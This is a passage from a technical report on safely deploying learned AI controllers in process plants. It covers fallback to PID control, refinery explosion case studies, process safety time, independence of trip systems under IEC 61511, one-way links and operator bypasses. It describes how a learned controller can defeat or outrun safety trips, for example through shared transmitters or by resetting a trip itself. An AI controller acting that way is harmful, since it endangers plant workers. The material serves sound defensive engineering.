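Bumpless transfer is suitable only when the present valve opening is roughly right. Suppose the learned controller has wrongly closed the outlet valve to 5% and the pressure has reached 15 bar, 3 bar above the setpoint. The proportional term is 30%, so tracking has set the integral term to −25% and the PID loop takes over at 5%. If the integral gain adds 0.1% per second for each bar of error, the integral term needs about half a minute to open the valve by another ten percentage points, while the pressure continues towards 16 bar. With its usual integral value of 42%, the loop would have opened the valve to 72% at once. A better fallback here would move the valve straight to a preset opening.

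Fallback can fail in other ways during an upset:

- A faulty transmitter may have caused the learned controller's bad output. A PID loop that uses the same transmitter inherits the fault.
- The learned controller may have been holding the process closer to a limit than the PID loop can, since engineers tuned the loop for calmer conditions.
- Where several learned controllers run one unit, as at Fadhili, switching one off leaves the others responding to a process that has just changed.
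- An operator who takes over has to understand the situation first. CISA warns that overreliance on AI can erode the skills for running equipment manually, and that problems with an AI in active control can escalate before operators notice them.

A fallback therefore needs its own permitted range. On the vessel, the hazard team might allow a bumpless transfer below 13 bar, require a preset outlet opening between 13 and 16 bar, and rely on the trip above 16 bar. The team also has to check that the preset opening doesn't overload the next unit. An automatic fallback should stay in force until someone re-enables the learned controller. Otherwise, control may keep switching between the two near the threshold.

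### Torrance, 2015: an explosion in standby

A doubtful fallback does not necessarily mean that a plant should simply shut down. Two refinery accidents bear on this question, though neither involved a learned controller. Both happened in fluid catalytic cracking (FCC) units, which break heavy oil into gasoline and lighter products. Hot catalyst powder circulates between a reactor full of hydrocarbon vapour and a regenerator, where air burns carbon deposits off the powder. Slide valves control the flow of catalyst between the vessels. If the air and the hydrocarbons mix, they can explode.

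The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes how strong vibration in an expander, a turbine driven by the regenerator's exhaust gas, caused the control system to put the unit into a standby mode called Safe Park on 16 February 2015. Safe Park closed the slide valves, stopped the oil feed, shut down the air blower and the expander, and admitted steam to the reactor. Hydrocarbons continued to circulate in the main column, the distillation column after the reactor. The electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust from the exhaust gas and produces sparks in normal operation, stayed on.

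In this mode, two barriers kept the hydrocarbons away from the air: a plug of catalyst on top of the closed slide valve, and enough steam to hold the reactor at a higher pressure than the column. Six years of abrasion had worn a gap of about 16 square inches in the valve, and the catalyst drained through it within minutes, leaving the steam as the only barrier.

Two days later, workers opened a flange to isolate the expander for repair, and steam blew out. To let them work there, operators cut the steam flow to the reactor riser from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds per hour. A management-approved procedure from a similar job in 2012 gave 2,000 as the minimum, but nobody had calculated that figure. This time a leaking heat exchanger had roughly doubled the column pressure. Hydrocarbons flowed back through the reactor and the worn valve to the precipitator, which exploded at 8:48 a.m. on 18 February.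 Debris landed close to tanks containing highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

ExxonMobil had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park but none for operating in it, and had set no limits at which the unit had to shut down completely. Operators relied on the valve's closed position and the steam flow, but safety depended on the catalyst level and the pressure difference between the reactor and the column. The gas analyzers detected carbon monoxide, on the assumption that any escaping hydrocarbons would partly burn, but in Safe Park the regenerator was too cool for them to burn.

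Managers knew that the valve was leaking. Notes from that morning include the question, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" (the Variance was the 2012 procedure). CSB found that they kept the unit in standby partly because it would restart faster and partly because they thought a complete shutdown might be more dangerous. Torrance is evidence against treating standby as a safe state, and CSB thought that loss of the pressure difference should have triggered a full shutdown. Putting the unit in Safe Park did not keep it safe for as long as it stayed there. The scope of *Functional safety* covers both reaching a safe state and staying in it, since a SIS has to "achieve or maintain" that state.

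CSB's *Status Change Summary* for the refinery's new owner records a written Safe Park procedure and new logic that switches off the precipitator when the main air blower stops. CSB's *Status Change Summary* for ExxonMobil sets out a policy of specifying and testing each safety-critical device for every mode, including standby and shutdown. A learned controller needs to be specified and tested in the same way. Steam is the barrier in a parked reactor, but a controller trained to save steam, as at Yokkaichi, might well treat it as waste.

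### Superior, 2018: an explosion during shutdown

On 26 April 2018, operators at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, were shutting down the FCC unit for planned maintenance. They had learned from Torrance and switched off the precipitator first. CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) found that the gas had flowed in the opposite direction to the flow at Torrance.

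UOP, the technology's licensor, advised raising the reactor pressure about 2 psi (0.14 bar) above the regenerator's during a shutdown, so that a reactor full of steam keeps the air away from the hydrocarbons. The refinery's procedure required the opposite, and operators following it kept the regenerator at least 3 psi above the reactor for almost the whole shutdown. Another worn slide valve let a large flow of air into the reactor. The air passed through the main column, and a compressor that was still running sent it on to the gas concentration unit, where light products are separated. Oxygen built up there for hours and also reacted with deposits that ignite in air.

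Two vessels exploded at 9:58 a.m. Thirty-six people sought medical attention, and debris punctured an asphalt tank, which caught fire. The pressures and temperatures in the gas concentration unit had not changed suddenly beforehand, so a trip based on either measurement would probably not have activated.

The Superior refinery accident refutes the claim that shutting down is always safe, at least for a shutdown that takes hours and passes through many intermediate conditions. It is weaker evidence against a trip that closes one valve on one vessel in a few seconds. According to the CSB's *Factual Investigative Update*, hazard analyses at both refineries had already identified the hazard of flow between the air and hydrocarbon sides, but the safeguards they listed were ineffective.

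### Safe states that need an order of steps

Some safe states exist only while the process keeps running, according to Instrumentation Tools, and others can be reached only through a series of intermediate states. A reactor that generates its own heat may need its feed stopped while the stirrer and cooling water keep running, because cutting all power would remove the cooling when it is most needed.

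The licensor's sequence for an FCC shutdown, as CSB describes it, begins by diverting the oil from the reactor and increasing the steam. Operators then raise the reactor pressure above that of the column and the regenerator. They feed a small flow of purge gas into the column, stop the compressors as gas production falls, and move the catalyst into the regenerator to cool. The air blower stops at about 300°F (150°C). Finally, a metal plate inserted between the reactor and the column replaces the steam barrier. If the steam stopped before the plate was in place, only the leaking slide valves would separate the air from the hydrocarbons.

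Where a SIF or an automatic sequence performs such steps, each step should begin only when a measurement confirms that the previous one has worked. At Torrance, a "slide valve closed" signal would have been wrongly accepted as confirmation, but a catalyst level reading would not have been. The specification also has to cover a sequence that stops halfway and give the state in which the process can wait. During the sequence, any learned controller should be off or confined to a task that engineers have tested it on in that mode.

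### Process safety time

The trip also has to bring the process to its safe state in time. Primatech's *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511* lists process safety time among the terms added to the standard in 2016. It is the period between a failure in the process or the BPCS and the hazardous event, if the SIF does not act. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, gives a nearly identical definition and adds that the SIS should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions.

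Consider a second, smaller vessel, again with invented figures. It runs at 8 bar, trips at 10 bar and must not exceed 16 bar. Once the pressure passes 10 bar, the SIF needs 18 seconds: 2 for the transmitter, 1 for the logic solver and 15 for a large shutoff valve to close. The hazard team assumed that a blocked outlet would raise the pressure by 0.1 bar per second. The time left after the trip point is then

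(16 − 10)/0.1 = 60 seconds

and the SIF finishes with 42 seconds to spare.

Now the plant installs a learned controller that moves both the inlet and outlet control valves. Unlike the old loop, it can open the inlet fully while closing the outlet. The pressure then rises by 0.4 bar per second, which leaves only 15 seconds.

| | 0.1 bar per second | 0.4 bar per second |
|---|---|---|
| From 8 bar to the trip point | 20 s | 5 s |
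| From the trip point to 16 bar | 60 s | 15 s |
| Process safety time | 80 s | 20 s |
| SIF response | 18 s | 18 s |
| Pressure when the shutoff valve has closed | 11.8 bar | 17.2 bar |

The pressure in the last row is slightly too high because the calculation uses full flow until the valve has closed. The trip is too slow, even though its 18-second response is shorter than the 20-second process safety time, because the process safety time starts at the failure and the SIF cannot act until the pressure reaches 10 bar.

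The SIF will act too late on every demand of this kind, so it provides no risk reduction for these demands. It will still pass its next proof test, and its calculated PFDavg is unchanged, because nothing in the SIS has changed.

### Rate limits and a new hazard analysis

The trip acts in time only if the pressure rises more slowly than 6 bar in 18 seconds, or 0.33 bar per second. A designer who wants the SIF to use no more than half the available time has to limit the rise to 0.17 bar per second. Lowering the trip point instead would mean tripping at 8.8 bar with no margin, close enough to normal operation to cause frequent unnecessary shutdowns. A faster shutoff valve would also help, but it costs money.

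Limiting how fast the controller may move the valves helps in some cases. Suppose that, with the limit, the pressure takes 100 seconds to go from steady, with balanced flow, to rising at the full 0.4 bar per second. Starting from 8 bar, it passes 10 bar after about 32 seconds, when it is rising at only 0.13 bar per second. The shutoff valve is closed 18 seconds later, when the pressure is about 12.9 bar.

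The same limit does not help if the controller has gradually opened both valves to increase production and the outlet then fails shut. The pressure immediately rises at 0.4 bar per second, although every valve command was slow and the pressure was normal until the failure. A cap on the inlet opening protects against this case too. If flow is roughly proportional to opening, a cap of 40% limits the rise to 0.16 bar per second and leaves 37.5 seconds after the trip point. A mechanical stop or a narrower inlet pipe can enforce the cap without software. The report later covers software limits and proof that the trip is in time from every state the controller can reach.

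The hazard team therefore has to repeat its analysis before the learned controller first moves a valve. It should calculate the fastest rise from the valve sizes, the supply pressure and any fixed limits, because rates seen in operation or simulation show only what the controller has done so far. On that basis, retraining the network does not change the worst case, but raising a cap, adding a valve to the controller's outputs or fitting a larger valve does. A plant could easily miss such a change, because the modification clause in *Functional safety* is titled "SIS modification", and an engineer who raises the inlet cap from 40% to 90% in the DCS has not modified the SIS. The plant's procedure for approving DCS changes has to require the hazard team to review that edit.

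## Independence between the learned controller and the trip system

The risk calculation for the vessel holds only if the trip is independent of the control system, meaning that a failure in the control system does not make a failure of the trip more likely:

P(control fails and trip fails) = P(control fails) × P(trip fails)

Engineers seek independence through separation (two transmitters instead of one) and diversity (transmitters that work differently or come from different makers). Neither guarantees it, because two separate transmitters measuring the same dirty gas can plug in the same week, and one blocked nozzle disables every transmitter connected to it, whatever the make.

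| What control and trip might share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Sensors | A transmitter that reads low makes the controller raise the pressure and hides the rise from the SIF |
| Logic | One crash or programming error stops both |
| Valves | A jammed valve starts the hazard and cannot close to end it |
| Power | A voltage surge damages both (a plain loss of power is less serious, since it trips a de-energize-to-trip SIF) |
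| Networks | Excess traffic or an intruder reaches both |
| Engineering tools | An engineer who means to edit a control limit edits the trip limit |
| People | One team builds the same misunderstanding of the process into both |

A learned controller and a trip system that share no hardware can still depend on the same simulator, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a plant uses one simulator both to train the controller and to calculate the process safety time. If the simulator understates the gas supply, the controller learns to move the valves too aggressively, and the calculated safety time is too long, so the trip acts too late.

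### What IEC 61511-1 requires

The requirements appear in several clauses of Part 1. The clause numbers below follow IEC (2016), except for clause 9.4, which comes from the extracts in Scribd's *BPCS Requirements*.

| Clause | Requirement, in short |
|---|---|
| 9.4 | Assess common-cause and dependent failures between protection layers, and between those layers and the BPCS |
| 11.2.2 | Treat anything in the SIS that can harm a SIF as part of the SIS, at the highest SIL it can affect |
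| 11.2.4 | Keep the SIS separate and independent from a BPCS that does not itself meet IEC 61511 |
| 11.2.9 | Consider all dependencies between the SIS, the BPCS and other layers |
| 11.2.10 | Do not share a device whose failure could both cause a demand and disable the SIF, unless an analysis confirms that the risk is acceptable |
| 11.2.12 | Make the SIS resilient against the identified security risks |
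| 11.7.2.6 and 11.7.2.7 | Confirm that information from the BPCS arrives correctly, and make sure that wrong information cannot compromise safety |
| 11.7.4.2 | Prevent the communication interface, the BPCS and peripherals from adversely affecting any SIF |
| 11.9.2 | Include common-cause failures in the calculated failure probability |

Clause 9.4 is numbered 9.5 in older documents. The marked-up text in *Functional safety* shows that the second edition deleted an earlier clause on SIL 4 and renumbered the later ones.

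Clause 11.2.4 requires separation only "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised", which is weaker than people often assume. On that condition, its notes allow the BPCS and the SIS to exchange information and share devices. Ed Marszal, the president of Kenexis and a contributor to the ISA84 committee since 1994, describes the clause as backpedaling within a single sentence. The alternative to separation is to qualify the whole BPCS under IEC 61511. Marszal thinks this generally makes a plant impossible to run, because even a setpoint change would need approval and paperwork.

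Clause 11.2.10 is the firmest rule against sharing a device between the controller and the trip, though it lets companies try to justify an exception by analysis. Guidance from IEC (2003), since replaced by a later edition, gives the example of one level sensor that serves both the controller and a high-level trip. If the sensor fails low, the controller opens the valve to raise the level, and the trip does not detect the overfilling. Under the guidance, sharing a sensor like this is difficult to justify even at SIL 1, and SIL 2 and above will normally need separate sensors. Kenexis goes further, arguing in an article that companies often cannot "assess away" the violation without a rigorous mathematical proof, which they will not be able to get.

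Sharing a device between the control system and the SIS is easier to defend when a failure of the device cannot cause a demand, as when the DCS only displays the reading of an SIS transmitter. Sharing three transmitters can also work if the controller uses the middle reading and the SIF trips when any two are high, because one transmitter that fails low then neither misleads the controller nor blocks the trip.

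Where the controller and the trip system share a valve, the 2003 guidance from IEC has the SIS act on a solenoid that removes the air directly at the actuator, so that the trip overrides the controller's command. This protects against a learned controller that wrongly commands the valve to open. It does not help if the valve cannot move, for instance because scale has jammed it or somebody has locked it open for a test, both of which the Process Improvement Institute lists as errors. A controller that moves the valve more often than its predecessor may also wear it differently, and IEC notes that a frequently moved valve can have a different failure rate from one that stays still.

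Clause 9.3 limits the protection a company may claim from the BPCS. One BPCS layer can count for a risk reduction factor of at most 10, and if the BPCS caused the demand, the company may claim only one such layer. If a learned controller in the DCS closes the vessel's outlet valve, the hazard team may claim either the alarm at 14 bar or an automatic fallback in the DCS, but not both, and the layer it claims must be sufficiently independent of the controller. In another Kenexis podcast episode, Marszal says fault-tree analysis supports this limit. Two functions that share only the DCS processor can reach a combined factor of 100, but the shared processor keeps the system from reaching 1,000.

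ISA's guidance on implementing these clauses, TR84.00.04, has covered the relationship between the BPCS and the SIS since its first edition. Control Global's *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs* previewed that edition in 2005.

TR84.00.09 extends the question of independence to security. Its previous edition, ISA's *Cybersecurity Related to the Functional Safety Lifecycle* (2017), treats cyber vulnerabilities as a significant potential source of common-mode failure, since one intrusion could disable several layers. It concludes that a company cannot adequately understand how independent its layers are if it ignores security. The current edition, ISA's *Cybersecurity Related to the Safety Lifecycle* (2024), covers safety controls, alarms and interlocks as well as the SIS, and aligns cybersecurity work with IEC 61511 and the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards. On the vessel, it would apply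 to the 14 bar alarm in the DCS as well as to the trip.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

A common-cause failure is one event that disables two or more devices meant to back each other up. Extracts on Scribd from the current Part 2 of IEC 61511 list plugged instrument lines, corrosion, environmental damage, software errors, power supplies and human errors among the causes. Reliability engineers usually model such failures with the beta factor (β), the fraction of a device's failures that also disable its identical backup.

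Suppose the designers give the vessel's SIF a second pressure transmitter, and a high reading from either one trips the process. Let each transmitter have 5×10⁻⁷ dangerous undetected failures per hour, a quarter of the figure for the whole channel. With an annual test, λT is 0.00438, so a single transmitter contributes λT/2, or 0.0022, to the PFDavg. For the pair,

PFDavg ≈ [(1 − β)·λT]²/3 + β·λT/2

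The first term covers separate failures of both transmitters in the same test interval, and the second covers common causes. If β were zero, the pair would contribute 0.0000064, about 340 times better than one transmitter. With β at 5%, the pair contributes 0.000115, only 19 times better than one transmitter, and about 95% of that comes from common causes. A third transmitter of the same type would therefore add little. Reducing β would help more, for example by using a different type of transmitter on its own nozzle.

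The 5% value for β is an assumption. Part 6 of IEC 61508 has a scoring method that gives values of roughly 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Diversity usually lowers β, but it also gives technicians more types of device to learn, which can increase maintenance errors. The guidance on using identical equipment for control and safety has become stricter. In 2003, IEC said this may be acceptable up to SIL 3, but the 2016 text mentions only SIL 1 and SIL 2.

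For copies of the same software, β can be close to 1. Two copies of a trained network with the same inputs calculate the same valve opening, even when it is wrong. According to a note to clause 9.3.5, a conventional hot backup controller also does not count as independent of the primary one. Marszal explains in the Kenexis episode that the backup takes over only if the system detects a fault in the primary. A network that outputs 5% when it should output 46% has still produced a valid number, so the system may not detect a fault.

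### When the learned controller reads the trip's transmitter

Now suppose the vessel has only one pressure transmitter, which serves the learned controller, the alarm and the SIF. It fails low at 5×10⁻⁷ per hour, or 0.0044 times a year. The controller receives a low reading and closes the outlet to restore the pressure. The real pressure rises past 14 and 16 bar without an alarm or a trip, and only the relief valve is left:

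0.0044 × 0.01 = 4.4×10⁻⁵ per year

The company tolerates 10⁻⁶, so this fault alone exceeds the target by a factor of 44. The calculation omits the SIF's PFDavg because the failure that creates the demand has already disabled the SIF. For shared equipment, the 2003 IEC guidance also prescribes multiplying the equipment's dangerous failure rate by the failure probability of the remaining layers, excluding the SIF.

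Separate transmitters reduce the figure, but not to zero. If β is 5%, common-cause failures of the two transmitters lead to a burst 2.2×10⁻⁶ times a year, still twice the target. If β is 1%, the figure is 4.4×10⁻⁷, but the sticking outlet valve already contributes 8.8×10⁻⁷, so the total is still slightly above the target. The team would need another measure, such as an alarm on the difference between gas inflow and outflow.

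So far the type of controller makes no difference, because a PID loop would also close the outlet. A learned controller that also receives the flows might even do better, if its training included faulty pressure readings. But a learned controller poses a particular difficulty because its dependence on a transmitter may not show on any drawing. Engineers often choose a network's inputs from the plant's data archive, which can contain the SIS readings alongside the DCS ones. The two pressures are nearly identical during training, so the network may come to rely on either. A fault in the SIS transmitter can then close the outlet valve and disable the trip, even though the plant has two transmitters and the drawing shows them as separate.

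Engineers can check whether the valve command depends on the SIS reading by lowering that reading in the simulator while holding every other input constant. It is more reliable to exclude SIS readings from the controller's inputs, along with any estimates that other programs calculate from them. If the controller needs these readings, clause 11.2.10 calls for the same analysis as for any other shared device.

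### Separate and integrated systems

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) distinguishes four ways of arranging control and safety equipment. The last column of the table is based on ISA's 2017 report, which counts security zones (groups of equipment that share security requirements).

| Arrangement | What control and safety share | Security zones |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No network, workstation, logic solver or input and output modules | 2 |
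| Interfaced | A simple data link between the logic solvers | 2 |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the engineering workstation | 2 with isolated networks, "partial 2" with a shared one |
| Common | The logic solver itself, sometimes including its processor | 1 |

If the BPCS and SIS are physically separate, a BPCS fault has fewer ways to affect the SIS and an assessor has less to analyse. Engineers can also change the BPCS without altering safety equipment, and they change it far more often than the SIS. This separation is more valuable with a learned controller, since each retraining is another change to the BPCS.

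There are also arguments for integrated systems. The 61508 Association says that when the equipment comes from two suppliers, their different design teams give only "some assurance" that the plant has dealt with common causes of failure. A single supplier of an integrated system has to address them explicitly, typically by building in diversity, and an outside certifier checks the result. The control and trip functions still have separate logic solvers and input and output modules. Operators can see control and trip status on the same screens, and the plant doesn't need a custom link between two makers' products.

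But a certificate applies to the product as supplied, and a plant can undo part of the independence when it configures the system. The Association warns that one team may end up engineering, modifying and maintaining both sides, and recommends separate documents and test procedures and, preferably, separate engineers. It also says that cyber risk grows with integration. A networked safety controller can be altered in practice. Attackers installed malware known as Triton on a refinery's safety system in 2017, and the US Department of Justice announced charges over it in 2022.

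An integrated system with separate logic solvers seems defensible for a plant with a learned controller, provided nothing on the control side can change the SIS program or its limits. On the shared workstation, an engineer who uploads a retrained network should not use an account that can also open the SIS program. A common system, in which control and safety code may run on the same processor, is much harder to defend, because under clause 11.2.2 a network that could disturb a SIF there would have to meet that SIF's SIL. The Association found few systems of this kind in 2017, while integrated ones were becoming more widespread.

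### One-way and read-only links

Most plant operators want the control side to receive some information from the SIS, such as the state of the shutoff valve or whether a trip has occurred. There are several ways to send it, and they differ in what the control side could send back to the SIS.

A hardwired signal uses a pair of wires and a contact that the SIS opens or closes. It usually carries a single fact, such as "tripped". With suitable electrical isolation, a fault in the DCS cannot reach the SIS through this connection.

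A read-only link carries many values over a network. The DCS requests a value, and the SIS interface returns it but rejects any write command. The link is one-way only in effect, because requests still travel to the SIS. The protection depends on the interface's software and settings, and a badly written program could overload the interface with requests. The validation requirements in clause 15.2.4, in the text from Scribd, include checking that the SIS communicates properly during a data overload.

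A data diode makes the link physically one-way. In a typical design, the SIS side has a light source and the control side has a detector, with no equipment to send light back. A software error on the control side therefore cannot send a message to the SIS through the diode.

Marszal says in the Kenexis podcast that bypass and reset commands routinely pass from the BPCS to the SIS. If a diode blocks these commands, the plant has to provide them by another route, such as key switches on a panel. Without a diode, IEC suggests letting the BPCS write only to selected SIS variables. The program that runs the learned controller doesn't need access to any of these variables, and the plant should block that access both at the SIS interface and in the controller's own settings. The section on overrides covers who may use a bypass.

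Even a perfect data diode restricts only messages, so the controller still acts on the process that the SIS measures, as in the earlier example where the pressure rose too fast for the trip to act in time.

### NAMUR's verification of requests

Some learned controllers and optimizers run outside the DCS, on a company server or in a cloud service. NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industry, has developed the NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) for connecting such software. Weber's *NOA Cooperation Kicks Off* describes it as a second channel that carries data out of the plant for monitoring, optimization and predictive maintenance without affecting the control system.

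An optimizer that can only read data cannot change anything in the plant, so its users soon want a way to send instructions back. Yokogawa's *Verification of Request* describes a demonstration in which a cloud application diagnoses valves and then sends operating and maintenance instructions to the control system's operators. NAMUR's recommendation NE 178 covers this return path. According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, NE 178 gives detailed advice on administering and operating verification systems, and companion recommendations cover the information models, the security gateways and the servers that collect the data.

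In this design, outside software submits a request, and the control system accepts it only after a check. If an optimizer requests a vessel pressure of 12.6 bar, for instance, the check could confirm that the request came from the optimizer, that 12.6 bar is within the permitted range of 11 to 13 bar, and that the vessel has not tripped. Engineers can write and test such rules without understanding how the optimizer calculated that pressure.

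The method suits occasional setpoint changes better than direct control. Requests that pass the check individually can still cause trouble together, for example by swinging the setpoint between 11 and 13 bar every minute, unless the rules also account for past requests. A learned controller that runs as a block inside the DCS, as in the new version of CENTUM, would bypass a check at the outer boundary. Verification protects the BPCS and does not replace the barrier in front of the SIS.

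The approach is still developing. Pakala and Diedrich (2024) developed a software model of it in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*. In its *Call for Experts*, PROFIBUS & PROFINET International seeks members for a new working group to support further development and implementation of the approach.

### A controller that does not know about a trip

One objection to complete independence is that the controller gets no signal that a trip has occurred. As described in the section on safe states, it may then respond to the falling pressure by closing the outlet, which could cause a second upset at restart.

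Model predictive control can have a problem similar to integral windup in a PID loop. Many versions calculate the gap between the measured pressure and the model's forecast, then add it to later forecasts on the assumption that it will last. If the SIF has shut the inlet and the vessel has fallen to 3 bar while the model still forecasts 12 bar, the correction is −9 bar. After the reset, the pressure climbs and the correction shrinks, but the forecast is still too low at each step, so the controller opens the outlet too late.

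If a learned controller uses recent history, its inputs still include data from the trip for some time after restart. If it also continues to learn in service, those data can impair its control for longer. They show a closed outlet and no rise in pressure, so the controller could learn that closing the outlet does not raise the pressure, which is false when the inlet is open.

Panagiotis Christofides, Helen Durand and colleagues have studied how to coordinate MPC with safety systems. *On integration of feedback control and safety systems* (Zhang, Wu, Durand and colleagues, 2018) simulates a reactor in which methyl isocyanate reacts with water, and a high-pressure flash drum, to examine how the two systems interact. *Process operational safety using model predictive control based on a process Safeness Index* (Albalawi, Durand and Christofides, 2017) defines an index of how safe the current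 combination of process conditions is, and adds a limit on that index to the controller's calculation.

This research gives good support for designing the control and safety actions together, since a controller that accounts for the trip's effect can avoid working against it. It gives weaker support for sharing calculations at run time. If the SIS used the same process model as the controller to decide when to trip, an error in that model could both cause the demand and suppress the trip. The studies also concern controllers with explicit models, so their results do not apply directly to a trained network.

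Plants usually let information flow only from the SIS to the controller, through the trip signal already described. This signal switches off the learned controller and presets the outlet. The ordinary DCS logic that receives it can also exclude the trip period from training data and keep the controller off after the reset until its history contains normal operation again. Engineers can test this logic completely, which they could not do if the signal were instead an input to the network.

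The link can fail without disabling the trip. A false "tripped" signal causes an unnecessary fallback, which may disturb production. If the signal is missing, the controller keeps running against a closed inlet, with the restart problems already described, but the SIF has still shut off the gas.

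## Overrides: takeover, manual trip and bypass

Suppose the pressure in the vessel has reached 13.5 bar and is still rising. The operator can switch off the learned controller and open the outlet valve by hand, which is a takeover. The operator can press a button that closes the inlet, which is a manual trip. If the operator believes that the SIS transmitter reads too high, they can have a technician block its signal so that the vessel won't trip at 16 bar, which is a bypass. Plant staff may call any of these an override. A takeover leaves the SIF ready to act, a manual trip closes the inlet before the SIF would, and a bypass disables the SIF.

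Clause 3.2.4 of the standard *Functional safety* defines a bypass as anything that prevents all or part of the SIS from working, and lists "override", "defeat", "disable", "force", "inhibit" and "muting" as synonyms. "Override" in a safety document therefore usually means a bypass, whereas a control engineer who says that operators can override the AI usually means a takeover.

| Act | On the vessel | Kind |
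|---|---|---|
| Inhibit | A technician blocks the pressure signal from the trip logic, while the screen still shows the reading | Bypass |
| Forced signal | An engineer fixes the signal at 12 bar in software | Bypass |
| Held output | The solenoid keeps its current whatever the logic solver calculates | Bypass |
| Bypass line | A pipe carries gas around the shutoff valve | Bypass |
| Start-up override | A trip on low pressure stays off while operators fill the vessel | Bypass for one phase of operation |
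| Reset | An operator releases the latch after a trip | None of the three: it ends a trip |

A start-up override is necessary when the normal condition before start-up looks like the hazard. Suppose the vessel has a second SIF that closes the inlet when the pressure is below 5 bar, because pressure that low could mean the outlet pipe has ruptured. An empty vessel is also below 5 bar, so nobody could fill it without an override.

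The effect of forcing a signal depends on the value. Forcing the transmitter's signal to 12 bar disables the trip, whereas forcing it to 18 bar causes a trip. An operator can also use a reset as a bypass if the reset works while the pressure is still above the limit.

### Manual trip, reset and takeover

Clause 11.2.8 requires a manual way to actuate the SIS final elements, such as an emergency stop button, that is independent of the logic solver, unless the safety requirements specification directs otherwise. On the vessel, designers could wire the button into the solenoid circuit, so that pressing it cuts the current even if the logic solver has frozen. A button on a DCS screen that sends a trip command to the logic solver does not meet the clause, though a plant may have one as well. Even the hardwired button depends on the shutoff valve, so if that valve has seized, the operator needs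 another way to stop the gas, such as a hand valve upstream.

Clause 11.2.7 requires the latch described earlier unless the specification directs otherwise, and clause 12.2.5 extends this requirement to the loss and return of power. The standard allows a manual, semi-automatic or automatic reset, depending on the specification. For the vessel, a sensible rule would let the control room operator reset the trip once the pressure is below the limit and someone has found the cause. The learned controller should not be able to reset the trip, since it may have caused it and might do so again.

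IEC 61511-1 has no specific requirements for a takeover, because the learned controller belongs to the BPCS. The reasoning behind the independent stop button still applies, so the takeover switch should act in the DCS, downstream of the learned controller, where it works even if the controller's program has hung and keeps sending its last output. Operators also need to know that they may use the switch without asking permission, since some at Yokkaichi telephoned first. The next section discusses whether operators notice a problem in time to take over.

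### Requirements for a bypass

| Subject | Clause | Requirement, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 11.7.2.2 | Minimize the need to bypass the system while hazards are present |
| Access | 11.7.2.3 | Protect bypass switches against unauthorized use, for example by key locks or passwords together with management controls |
| Remaining protection | 11.7.3.2 | Bypasses should leave alarms and manual shutdown working |
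| Alert | 11.8.3 | Alert the operator to any bypass, by an alarm or an operating procedure |
| Time | 11.8.4 | Define the maximum time in bypass while the process runs |
| Compensating measures | 11.8.5, 16.2.3 | Provide other measures that keep the process safe, with limits on duration and process conditions |
| Hazard analysis | 16.2.4 | Keep running only if an analysis has found that those measures reduce the risk enough |
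| Forced signals | 11.8.6 | Do not use forcing as part of a program or operating procedure; force signals with the SIS in service only under procedures, access security and an announcement or alarm |
| Training | 16.2.6 | Train operators on when and how to use bypass and manual shutdown switches |
| Records | 16.2.7 | Authorize and indicate every bypass, and record its status in a log |
| Before start-up | 15.2.4, 15.2.8 | Check that bypasses and start-up overrides work, then return bypasses to normal and remove commissioning overrides |

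Some of the standard's requirements for bypasses are weaker than people often assume. It requires a defined maximum time for a bypass, but only suggests, in a note, enforcing that time automatically or limiting how many bypasses may be active at once. It also allows an operating procedure in place of an alarm. A plant with a learned controller has good reason to choose the stricter option in both cases, because the controller will keep moving valves whether or not the trip is available.

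ISA's TR84.00.04 (2020) gives guidance on manual trips and TR84.00.03 on bypasses. The British counterpart, EEMUA's *Application of IEC 61511 to safety instrumented systems in the process industries* (EEMUA 222, 2025), has no separate chapter on bypasses. Its headings on operation and maintenance and on change control come closest, and both are relevant. Blocking a transmitter for a two-hour test is maintenance, but if the signal is still blocked three months later, the plant has in effect modified its SIS and ought to treat the bypass as a modification.

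The time limit can be related to the SIL. If technicians bypass the vessel's high-pressure SIF for h hours a year with the process running, then

PFDavg ≈ 0.0088 + h/8,760

The vessel needs a safety function with an average probability of failure on demand of 0.01 or less, which leaves about 11 hours of bypass a year. A bypass forgotten for a week adds 0.019 to that average and drops the function to SIL 1. The yearly average also doesn't show the risk during the bypass, when the expected frequency of a burst is 100 times what the company tolerates.

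Compensating measures are meant to reduce the risk during those hours. The plant could lower the vessel's pressure to 8 bar and station someone at the hand valve with a radio and a separate gauge. It should also switch the learned controller to fallback, since the missing trip was there partly to protect against a controller closing the outlet. The ordinary 14 bar alarm is not enough, because under clause 11.3.1 an alarm on which a compensating measure depends counts as part of the SIS, and this one is in the DCS.

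### Illiopolis, 2004: an air hose on the wrong reactor

Formosa Plastics made PVC at Illiopolis, Illinois, from vinyl chloride, which is highly flammable. Operators started and monitored the reactors from the upper level of the building and emptied them from panels on the lower level. An interlock kept each reactor's bottom valve closed while the pressure was above 10 psi (0.7 bar). The operator who opened the valve died, so the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) reconstructs the most likely sequence from the positions of valves and hoses and from interviews:

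1. At about 10:30 p.m. on 23 April, an operator who was cleaning reactor D306 went to the lower level to drain the wash water.
2. The operator went by mistake to D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four reactors. It was in the middle of a batch, at about 70 psi.
3. The bottom valve did not respond to the switch, because the interlock was holding it closed. The operator probably thought the valve was faulty.
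4. The operator disconnected the valve's air hoses and attached an emergency air hose, which opened the valve directly.
5. With the drain valve also open, the reactor emptied into the building, releasing about 15,000 pounds (6.8 tonnes) of vinyl chloride. It exploded within about five minutes.

Five workers died and three were severely injured. Two of the dead had been at the controls above the reactor. Nobody had told them about the bypass, and they were probably trying to deal with what they thought was a malfunction.

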